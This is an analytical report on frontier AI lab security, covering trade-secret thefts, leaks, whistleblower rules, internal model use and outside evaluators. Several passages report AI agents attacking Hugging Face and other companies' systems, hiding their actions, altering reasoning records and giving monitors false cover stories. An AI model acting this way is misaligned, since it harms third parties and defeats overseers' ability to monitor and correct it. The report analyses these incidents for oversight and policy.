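OpenAI was quicker to publicise a failed attack. In October 2024 it announced that a suspected China-based group, SweetSpecter, had posed as a ChatGPT user earlier that year and emailed its staff. The attachments contained software that could take screenshots and copy data. Fortune (2024) reports that the attack failed and that OpenAI contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted.

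### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he moved more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to Voice of America's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and then founded his own AI company. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

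The files described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Some were blueprints for chips meant to reduce Google's dependence on Nvidia. Nobody could run a model from these files, but a company needs this kind of system before it can start a large training run.

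According to the 2024 indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into the notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which got past Google's monitoring. In December 2023 Google noticed another upload, which he had made from China. He told an investigator that he had only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google found the earlier uploads at the end of that month, when it checked the logs of his past activity after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup.

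About 19 months had passed since the first upload. Google had the evidence in its logs all along but checked them only after hearing about Ding's other job.

The Department of Justice announced Ding's arrest in March 2024. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

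MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding was appealing by October 2026. That month the US government sanctioned his company, a Beijing investment firm and three of the firm's funds and affiliates.

The ruling makes Ding's case a poor example of state espionage, which is how politicians often describe AI theft. The case is more worrying for what it suggests about detection. A disorganised thief went unnoticed for 19 months at Google, a company with long experience in security, so a careful one might never be caught.

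### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, and the case became public on 13 October. He is presumed innocent and has not been tried.

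The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the prosecutors' case. People in that room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and OpenAI's technical progress. Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings there, but cameras recorded him near the room on several dates before the device was discovered. OpenAI concluded that it had been installed around 28 September.

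Prosecutors also allege that he used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars, and where executives met outside partners. The questions date from 17 August to 16 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a news site's summary of the complaint and press coverage. One was "can you list today's meeting in this room". These questions and the alleged searches about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia suggest how an internal AI tool could help someone choose where and when to listen without opening restricted files.

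Prosecutors say that on 5 October Alfozan entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet and a second, similar recorder. Prosecutors also cite chatbot prompts about building and hiding such a device. The prompts came from an account they associate with his wife, but it shared several identifiers with his own.

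OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. His lawyer at the time called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said that a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia was "prepaid" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought the tickets on which the engineer's wife and son had left the country (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*).

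Investigators later found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Prosecutors say dozens of them are recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of which may include trade secrets. If that is right, the recording began weeks before 28 September, and OpenAI had been losing information for most of a month when it found the device.

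The defence answers that prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or was an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors reply that their investigation isn't finished. On 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. He must pay half the bond, and three long-term friends guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Jury selection should begin on 20 January.

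Limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to weights would not have stopped the recorder, whoever planted it. Executives have to discuss the next training run, and a microphone in the room can pick up its timing, size and purpose without access to the company's network. This is why RAND's stricter security levels include measures for rooms, phones and travel as well as for computers.

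### Staff who join a rival

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok models in July, when he was about to join OpenAI. xAI says he admitted at a meeting in August to taking files and trying to hide it, and that it then found more of its material on his devices.

A month later xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had recruited several xAI employees to get trade secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint because xAI had not described misconduct by OpenAI, as opposed to its new employees. The judge allowed xAI to amend the complaint.

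Musk was already suing OpenAI over becoming a business, so xAI's account comes from a hostile competitor. The dismissal also shows how hard it is to prove that a rival benefited. An employer can see in its own logs that files were copied, but not whether anyone opened them at the new company. It has even less chance of tracing a method that a departing researcher remembers.

### Accidents and suppliers

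Anthropic twice published its own secrets by mistake in the last week of March 2026. First, someone misconfigured the software behind the company's website and left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. The files included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model the company had finished training but not yet made public knowledge. Outside security researchers found the files, and Anthropic cut off public access to them after a journalist asked about the leak.

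Five days later Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, its programming agent, with a file that let anyone reconstruct roughly 512,000 lines of source code. An outside researcher noticed within hours, and copies spread faster than Anthropic could have them taken down. The company blamed human error both times. The code showed competitors how Anthropic gets a model to work through long tasks and which features the company had not yet released, though it contained no model weights.

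Neither accident involved an attacker. Anthropic has more than 100 controls on model weights, but they could not have stopped either accident, because both happened in departments whose job is to publish things.

Suppliers can lose a lab's secrets too. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to write and grade training material for AI labs, confirmed a breach at the end of March 2026. Attackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used software library, and Mercor was one of many companies that installed the compromised library. Mercor's files could have revealed what several competing labs were teaching their models. Meta reportedly suspended its work with Mercor while it investigated.

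In April a small group of outsiders reportedly used Mythos, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations, through a contractor's systems. They had partly guessed the model's online address from the way Anthropic named earlier models. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the group had got beyond the contractor's systems.

Something similar had happened to OpenAI in November 2024, when artists with early access to its video model Sora put up a web page that let the public use it, in protest at how the company treated them. The page stayed online for about three hours, according to Digital Trends. In both cases people could use an unreleased model for a while, but they didn't get its weights and the company could cut them off.

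Nobody can withdraw model weights once they leak. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sending the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, someone posted them on the forum 4chan. Meta adapted by letting almost anyone download the next version. In January 2024, a version of an older model from the French company Mistral was leaked by an employee of one of its early customers. Both developers had chosen to give copies to outsiders, so these cases are weak evidence of how well a lab protects weights it keeps to itself.

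### Who had warned OpenAI?

After the 2023 break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo. He argued that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about why he was dismissed. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had dismissed him for leaking other information, but that the real motive was political. In a podcast interview that June, he described the leak as a brainstorming document on safety he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He also said the company had told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation".

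Neither side has published documents that would settle the matter. Both agree that he wrote the memo and that the company accused him of a leak. Even if the leak was the only reason, colleagues who knew about the memo may have become more reluctant to write their own.

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters in November 2026 that other employees had complained about security to OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. AsiaOne reports that these employees thought the controls were so lax that foreign governments could get sensitive information fairly easily. Some believed that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Several former employees said the news of the recorder had not surprised them.

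Two employees also emailed top executives in the months before OpenAI's models escaped from testing in July 2026, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The newspaper also reports that OpenAI at first dismissed security flaws that independent researchers had found. The company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on such reports.

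Responding to the Reuters account, another OpenAI spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that the company is among the most targeted organisations in the world, that it invests heavily in security, and that its recent actions "show that programme doing its job". Matt Knight, then its head of security, had told the Times in 2024 that the investment began years before ChatGPT. His statement doesn't contradict the employees, who complained that the protection was inadequate, not absent.

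OpenAI's staff found the recorder and identified a suspect within days, which partly supports Widmann. But if the prosecutors are right about the September recordings, the programme missed them for weeks. OpenAI had moved engineers to security in August, before anyone found the recorder, and it announced its security sprint the day before Reuters published its report, as EconoTimes notes.

The number of warnings is uncertain. Most of the sources are anonymous, so the same person may have spoken to both news organisations, and employees who were satisfied with the company's response had little reason to call a reporter. But the accounts, which span about four years, agree that managers put speed first when security would have slowed them down. Employees at Google DeepMind or Anthropic may have made similar complaints that haven't reached the press.

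### How many thefts would stay unknown?

The known cases came to light in different ways, and some took far longer than others.

| Case | How it came to light | Time from first loss to public knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Google files (Ding) | A tip about his startup, then old logs | 22 months |
| OpenAI's internal forum | Two people told a newspaper | About a year and a half |
| xAI files (alleged) | The company's own investigation | About a month |
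| Recordings at OpenAI (alleged) | Staff found the device | About six weeks |
| Claude Code | An outside researcher noticed | Hours |

Accidental exposures are easy to count because the person who notices is usually an outsider who can tell everyone. A theft becomes public only if the company detects it and then announces it, goes to court or has staff who talk. OpenAI detected the 2023 break-in, but the public would probably never have heard of it if two people hadn't talked. Known cases therefore almost certainly overrepresent accidents and underrepresent thefts by skilled attackers.

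For the same reason, OpenAI's long list doesn't prove that its security is worse than its competitors'. The company has had more attention from journalists and more former employees willing to speak to them.

None of these cases involved the theft of secret weights from a frontier lab's own systems, but such thefts could have happened without becoming public. If *n* have happened, and each independently has the same chance *d* of becoming public, the chance that the public knows of none is (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

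| Chance that a theft becomes public | If 1 has happened | If 5 have happened | If 20 have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | Almost zero |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 36% |

If half of all thefts became public, a clean record would be good evidence that there had been very few. But if each theft by a leading intelligence service has only a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the service could have stolen weights five times and the record would probably still be clean. Nobody knows *d*, but the Google case suggests that it was not very high in 2022, even for a clumsy thief, though labs have improved their monitoring since then.

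The record also lags behind events. If every theft took as long to surface as Ding's did, the public in December 2026 would not yet know about any that began after February 2025. The labs have done most of their spending on training, and produced their most valuable models, since then.

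## What does secrecy cost safety work and outside oversight?

Facts that would help a rival build a model would often also show whether the model is dangerous. The evaluator METR, which handles many such facts for the labs, puts internal incidents in its most sensitive class of information, together with architectures, training processes and release dates (METR, 2026). A lab that hides all of this from spies may also hide it from its own safety staff, its directors, governments and the public. For example, OpenAI did not tell the public or the FBI about its 2023 break-in, so neither could judge how well the company was protecting its technology.

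Most of the evidence on outside access comes from Anthropic and METR, which both want their arrangement to look worthwhile. Some of the evidence on conditions inside the labs comes from unnamed employees.

### Can safety staff see enough?

People who assess a model's risks may need to know how the lab trained it as well as how it behaves. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read this text for signs of deception. If training penalises reasoning that looks bad, a model may learn to hide that reasoning and still misbehave. Delaney and colleagues mention at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models this way, affecting Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was uncertain how much the Mythos Preview incident had changed that model's reasoning.

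Someone who tested only the finished model would see harmless-looking text and could not tell whether training had taught the model to conceal something. They would need the training records, which a lab is likely to restrict to a small group of staff.

If a project's leaders decide who joins its tent, they can leave out a reviewer who might delay their work. The published accounts of the Strawberry tent don't mention whether it included safety staff, so they aren't evidence that the tent hid a danger from those staff. A lab can prevent such exclusions by admitting a few risk assessors to every compartment. Like the five coordinators in the earlier example, they would add only a small risk of a leak, which seems worth accepting for an informed safety review.

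Directors depend even more on what managers choose to tell them. Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board in November 2023, said the following year that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI had expected little from the product, and similar models were already on sale, so her account doesn't show that managers hid a danger. But directors who aren't told about a launch beforehand are unlikely to know much about the next training run.

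### Leaving agreements and whistleblowers

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's website, that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the agreement after signing, could lose all the equity they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars.

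A company can protect its training methods with an ordinary confidentiality clause. A ban on criticism also covers opinions based entirely on public information, so it mainly protects the company's reputation. The people who signed couldn't mention the agreement, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or was afraid of losing money.

Within about a week, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity. It dropped the ban from its standard exit paperwork and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity, but Vox, where Piper worked, then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take equity back. That July, Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar bans on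 criticism and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

Employees must keep what they learn at work confidential even after they leave, so anyone who wants to warn outsiders about an unreleased model needs someone they may legally tell. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise risks anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets, but wanted to be free to raise their concerns publicly until such a channel existed.

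California's SB 53 gives some protection to whistleblowers at frontier developers. It bars these companies from punishing certain employees for telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass the reports on to their directors every quarter. These rules protect secrets fairly well because the information goes to officials or directors rather than to the press.

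However, this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something alarming during pretraining may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law protects anyone who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations. If a lab's compartments exclude its risk staff, the employees with the best protection may see little that they could report.

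### Unreleased models

Outsiders may not know that a model exists while a lab's staff are already using it. OpenAI's staff used GPT-4 for about six months before its release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. According to Delaney and colleagues, internal models often have access to the lab's code, training systems and security controls, and some staff may use versions without the usual safety filters.

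The gap between internal and public models may be growing. *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios article (Mills, 2026), cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. According to the sources, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or given monitors a false "cover story". Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

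The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter. But some of what they describe is already public. An unreleased version of Claude helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and noted that the company had delayed pretraining.

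Keeping the strongest models inside the companies, which some people see as a solution, would make misuse by customers harder, but independent researchers could no longer test the models. The lab's own staff would still use them, and a model that nobody else has is a more valuable target for thieves.

*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), published in Fortune, reports on a September briefing by Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI, who worry about how labs run models internally. Chan said that internal models had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that labs sometimes ran them without safeguards. He thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents, but did not name any. He also said the evaluations labs publish before a release may not represent how they actually use the model.

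The companies have confirmed part of this. OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off during the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, and its own report showed that its monitoring failed to flag the agents' activity. When Anthropic's models broke into three companies' systems, they were running without the monitoring used on public versions.

A lab can have a good reason to switch safeguards off, because it can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. Safety then depends on containment and monitoring, which outsiders can't check. Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to hide their actions and alter the record of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review such records "super, super unreliable". So even a lab that wants to report an incident fully may not know everything that happened.

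Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The case for this is strong, because if a duty begins only at release, as California's model report requirement does, a lab can avoid it by keeping the model for itself. The lab could then use the model to speed up its research and enter the next training run with an advantage that nobody outside has examined.

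### What should a report on internal use contain?

In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed a standard report that would meet the rules of California, New York and the EU. A lab would write one whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue, with evidence, that this use was acceptably safe.

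A lab must report on a model that poses more risk than anything the lab has released. The model might be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or has been through a new kind of training that makes bad intentions harder to rule out. If the new model undermines the lab's previous safety argument, the lab must send the regulator an update within 14 days. The lab also reports every three months, in case many small changes have added up.

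Under this rule, regulators would have heard about Mythos Preview by 10 March, four weeks before the public did. With quarterly reports alone, they might not have heard until after the announcement.

The lab has to consider both a model that misbehaves on its own and an insider who misuses or steals a model. It gives evidence about the means, motive and opportunity of each.

| Danger | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
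|---|---|---|---|
| The model misbehaves | Skill at research, hacking and hiding its reasoning | Behaviour when it seems to be unwatched; past misbehaviour | Its permissions, and the share of bad acts that monitors catch |
| An insider misuses or steals the model | How much more it helps with weapons than public models do | Staff vetting and security violations | How many people have each kind of access, and who approves it |

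The authors expect that as models improve, it will become harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks the means to do harm. A model with broad access may eventually have both the skill and the opportunity, so the lab would have to show that the model isn't inclined to do harm. Inclination is also the hardest to measure, because models sometimes only pretend to share their developers' aims.

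The lab would publish a summary but could remove trade secrets and dangerous details. It would give regulators the evidence on insiders in a separate confidential annex, because a list of access rules and alarms would help a thief plan a theft. The lab would also have to present the best arguments against its own conclusion and explain any evidence it left out.

Regulators would learn a good deal from the report, such as how many people can access the model's weights and whether AI helps approve training runs, without learning how to train a model. But the report is due only once the model is in use, too late to affect the decision to train it. The lab also has to show only that internal use adds little risk compared with publicly available AI. That standard becomes easier to meet as competitors release stronger models, even if the danger grows. The paper also acknowledges that reports are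 of limited value unless regulators can assess them.

### How much survives redaction?

Anthropic publishes risk reports with passages removed and shows METR a fuller version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR saw five passages of the February 2026 report that the public did not. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In its review that May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

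METR also saw the private version of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who read just the public version would have had only Anthropic's judgement.

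Anthropic can remove confidential material from METR's publications, and METR can disclose the removal and whether the missing material mattered. This can leave outsiders very little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

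Secrecy limited other investigations much less. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In their account, reposted by beSpacific (2026), they state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. METR makes a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

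The subject probably explains the difference. Investigators can describe what a group of agents did without revealing how OpenAI trained them, but it is much harder to explain how quickly AI is improving a lab's research without revealing the improvements themselves. Labs can sometimes publish a result without the method, as OpenAI did with its record of pretraining loss. But secrecy and oversight conflict most over how fast the next model is coming and what is driving that pace.

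### Evaluators inside the lab

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a model shortly before release is not enough. The Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument doesn't depend on who does the evaluating.

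Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic began giving METR access in October and is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and about the same access as its own risk team, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). It encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues in that team. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports and doesn't pay METR, which accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. Altman had praised the idea, but OpenAI had not announced a plan of its own by 19 October.

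Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and too many personal ties to the labs, and because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

METR's record is evidence against the charge that it simply approves what Anthropic says. It publicly criticised the February report, and METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise in which one of METR's staff found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring. Anthropic could still end the arrangement, but METR could then tell the public, which would embarrass Anthropic because it has promised openness to evaluators.

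Bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas METR can't stop a training run, which weakens the comparison between them. Even legal powers don't guarantee a good result. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had seen weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

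### Is every reader another possible leak?

Labs can object that each evaluator, regulator or safety reviewer who learns a secret might leak it. The added risk is real but small. With the invented leak rate used earlier, adding six evaluators to a core of 30 people would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 3.0 to 3.5 per cent.

An evaluator's computers may be a larger weakness than its staff. METR works with several competing labs, so one successful break-in could expose secrets from all of them. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public models on METR's account, and they used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks before METR noticed. In May, other attackers systematically searched METR's systems, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. At the time, a flaw in a public website left some sensitive model data accessible. An independent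 researcher told METR about the flaw, and METR believes nobody took the data.

METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public websites from its internal systems. It already had rules much like those labs use to compartmentalise information. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, background checks, and animal code names such as "playful-panda" for unreleased models. Only the people evaluating a model can see its answers. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions and are warned that even denying they have access to a model can reveal something.

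Anthropic's arrangement removes part of the danger, because evaluators who use the company's equipment in its offices don't need to keep copies elsewhere. They can still repeat what they read, as any employee can.

A lab could reduce the risk further by showing evaluators only what a particular question requires. To check whether training taught a model to hide its reasoning, evaluators need to know what the lab rewarded, but probably not how it chose the pretraining data. But if the lab decides what they need, it can leave out evidence that would have worried them, and they may never learn that it exists.

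## Do these practices show concern about model risk?

OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing how it made GPT-4, and a lab could have several reasons for most of its precautions. Those precautions are evidence of concern about model risk only if, without that concern, the lab would have made different decisions about what to keep secret or which controls to install.

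Outsiders have to infer a lab's motives from its actions and its leaders' statements about those actions. They can also draw on the arguments of critics and supporters, though many of them have a stake in the answer.

### Five motives and what they predict

| Motive | What the lab hides | From whom | When controls tighten | What cost it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Methods, plans, release dates | Rivals, and staff who may join them | When a rival catches up | Less than its lead is worth |
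| Espionage | Methods and weights | Foreign states and their recruits | After a spying attempt or an official warning | Slower work on the most valuable secrets |
| Legal exposure | Data sources, incidents, internal warnings | Claimants, courts, regulators | After a lawsuit or a new law | Less than the damages it expects |
| Reputation with investors | Break-ins, poor results | Investors and the press | Before it raises money | Visible measures that cost little |
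| Model risk | Dangerous models and the methods for making them, but not the fact that they are dangerous | Anyone who could misuse them, and the model itself | When tests reveal a dangerous ability | Lost time and revenue, even when nobody is watching |

A lab has some reason to keep its training plans from outsiders whether it worries about rivals, lawsuits, investors or model risk. These motives differ most in whether they give the lab a reason to disclose that its model behaved dangerously. A lab that worries about model risk might disclose it so that other labs can avoid the same mistake, while a lab that worries mainly about the other three gains nothing by doing so.

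Protecting a method from competitors and assessing the model's risk also call for different decisions about safety staff. A lab should admit as few people as possible to the project to keep the method secret, but it has to let risk assessors in to find out whether the model is dangerous.

Investors can press a lab both to protect what they have paid for and to release new models soon. The Reuters report published on AsiaOne noted that extra security could slow progress and possibly complicate the stock-market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning.

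### How much does secrecy prove?

Suppose someone has no opinion about a lab and gives each motive a 20 per cent chance of being the main one. They then learn about something the lab did, and ask how likely a lab with each main motive would have been to do it. When the starting chances are equal, Bayes' rule gives

chance that model risk is the main motive = *p*(model risk) ÷ sum of *p* for all five motives

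where *p* is the probability that a lab with that motive would act in this way. All the probabilities in the table are invented.

| Main motive | Hides its training methods | Delays a large run at real cost | Reveals something that damages the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 95% | 2% | 5% |
| Espionage | 95% | 10% | 5% |
| Legal exposure | 80% | 5% | 3% |
| Reputation with investors | 80% | 5% | 2% |
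| Model risk | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| **Chance of model risk afterwards** | **20%** | **48%** | **57%** |

For secrecy, the calculation is 0.90 ÷ 4.40, or 20 per cent, the same probability the person started with. Even ten separate acts of secrecy, each with these probabilities, would leave the figure at 20 per cent.

A costly delay is much better evidence, even though a lab driven by model risk would delay only one time in five in this example, because other labs would delay less often still. If the delay is cheap or popular, those labs might delay more often. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay, its shares rose about 7 per cent as the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). If a lab that cared mainly about investors would announce such a delay 15 per cent of the time instead of 5, the chance that the lab is driven by model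 risk falls from 48 to 38 per cent.

Anthropic's audience included critics as well as investors. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its office on the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic recruits people on its reputation for safety, so it had reason to answer such criticism.

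Some disclosures also damage a company more than others. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes a 244-page report that Anthropic published in April 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because it was so good at hacking. The report was a warning, but it also showed customers that Anthropic had a very capable model. Admitting a failure is harder to use as an advertisement. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models broke into parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the attack on Hugging Face, which could have made it public itself, but outsiders would have had trouble discovering the internal break-in. OpenAI still used the admission to argue for giving defenders advanced AI, which the company sells.

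### Promises that are expensive to break

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines how actors can make their intentions credible through "costly signals". These are statements or actions that the sender can't back down from without political, reputational or financial loss. The report distinguishes four kinds, and the labs have used all of them.

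A lab can tie its hands with a public commitment, as Anthropic did when it promised to pause training. It can accept sunk costs, which it pays from the start, for example by building isolated systems for its weights. Instalment costs come later and continue, like the 20 per cent extra computing power that OpenAI expects to use to monitor some of its training. Reducible costs are ones the lab may earn back, such as the cost of moving researchers into alignment, because a model that does what customers want is easier to sell.

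Anthropic's withdrawn promise shows the limits of the first method. The company could break the promise without paying a fine, and critics' anger didn't stop it from raising $81 billion nine months later. Sunk and instalment costs are more reliable evidence, because the money is gone whatever the lab does next. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds two complications: companies may see costs differently from governments, and transparency about precautions can conflict with security.

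Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, was one of the paper's three authors. The paper gave Anthropic credit for holding back its chatbot Claude in 2022 until after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The New York Times reported that Altman complained to Toner about the paper, partly because US regulators were investigating OpenAI at the time. His objection makes sense as a concern about reputation and legal exposure, but it doesn't show whether the paper was right about either company.

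### Applying the test

For each practice, the table gives the motives that best explain it and an assessment of how strongly it suggests that the lab cared about model risk.

| Practice | Motives that fit best | Support for model risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders expect to become less open, 2016 | Model risk | Moderate, since they wrote privately and had no product |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-4's design, 2023 | Competition | Weak |
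| OpenAI keeps its break-in quiet, 2023 | Reputation | None |
| Anthropic limits who knows its methods, 2023 | Competition, espionage | Weak |
| OpenAI uses tents and blocks outgoing connections, 2024–25 | Competition, espionage | Weak |
| Google DeepMind delays papers, 2025 | Competition, reputation | Weak |
| Anthropic secures weights under ASL-3, 2025 | Model risk, espionage | Moderate |
| Labs commit money in stages, all years | Avoiding waste | None |
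| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, 2026 | Competition | Counts against it |
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra, 2026 | Model risk, legal exposure | Moderate |
| OpenAI admits the break-in by its own models, 2026 | Model risk, legal exposure | Moderate |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, 2026 | Model risk, espionage, reputation | Strong, unless the run wasn't ready |

OpenAI's founders discussed the danger of sharing powerful AI before they had anything to sell. From 2023 to 2025, competition explains most of what the company did, and its chief scientist said this was true of GPT-4. In August 2026, OpenAI began to restrict work on a model because of what that model might be able to do, which is when a lab concerned about model risk would be expected to act. But its models had attacked another company by then, so its lawyers would probably have recommended similar restrictions anyway.

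Anthropic has provided the best evidence of concern about model risk and some of the clearest evidence against it. It tightened security when a model's abilities warranted it, but narrowed the security standard eight days before applying it. The record on Google DeepMind is too thin for a firm judgement. Hassabis objected to open-sourcing AI on safety grounds in 2016, but the known restrictions on the lab's papers look commercially motivated, and there is little public evidence about its internal controls.

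### The argument that safety suits the business

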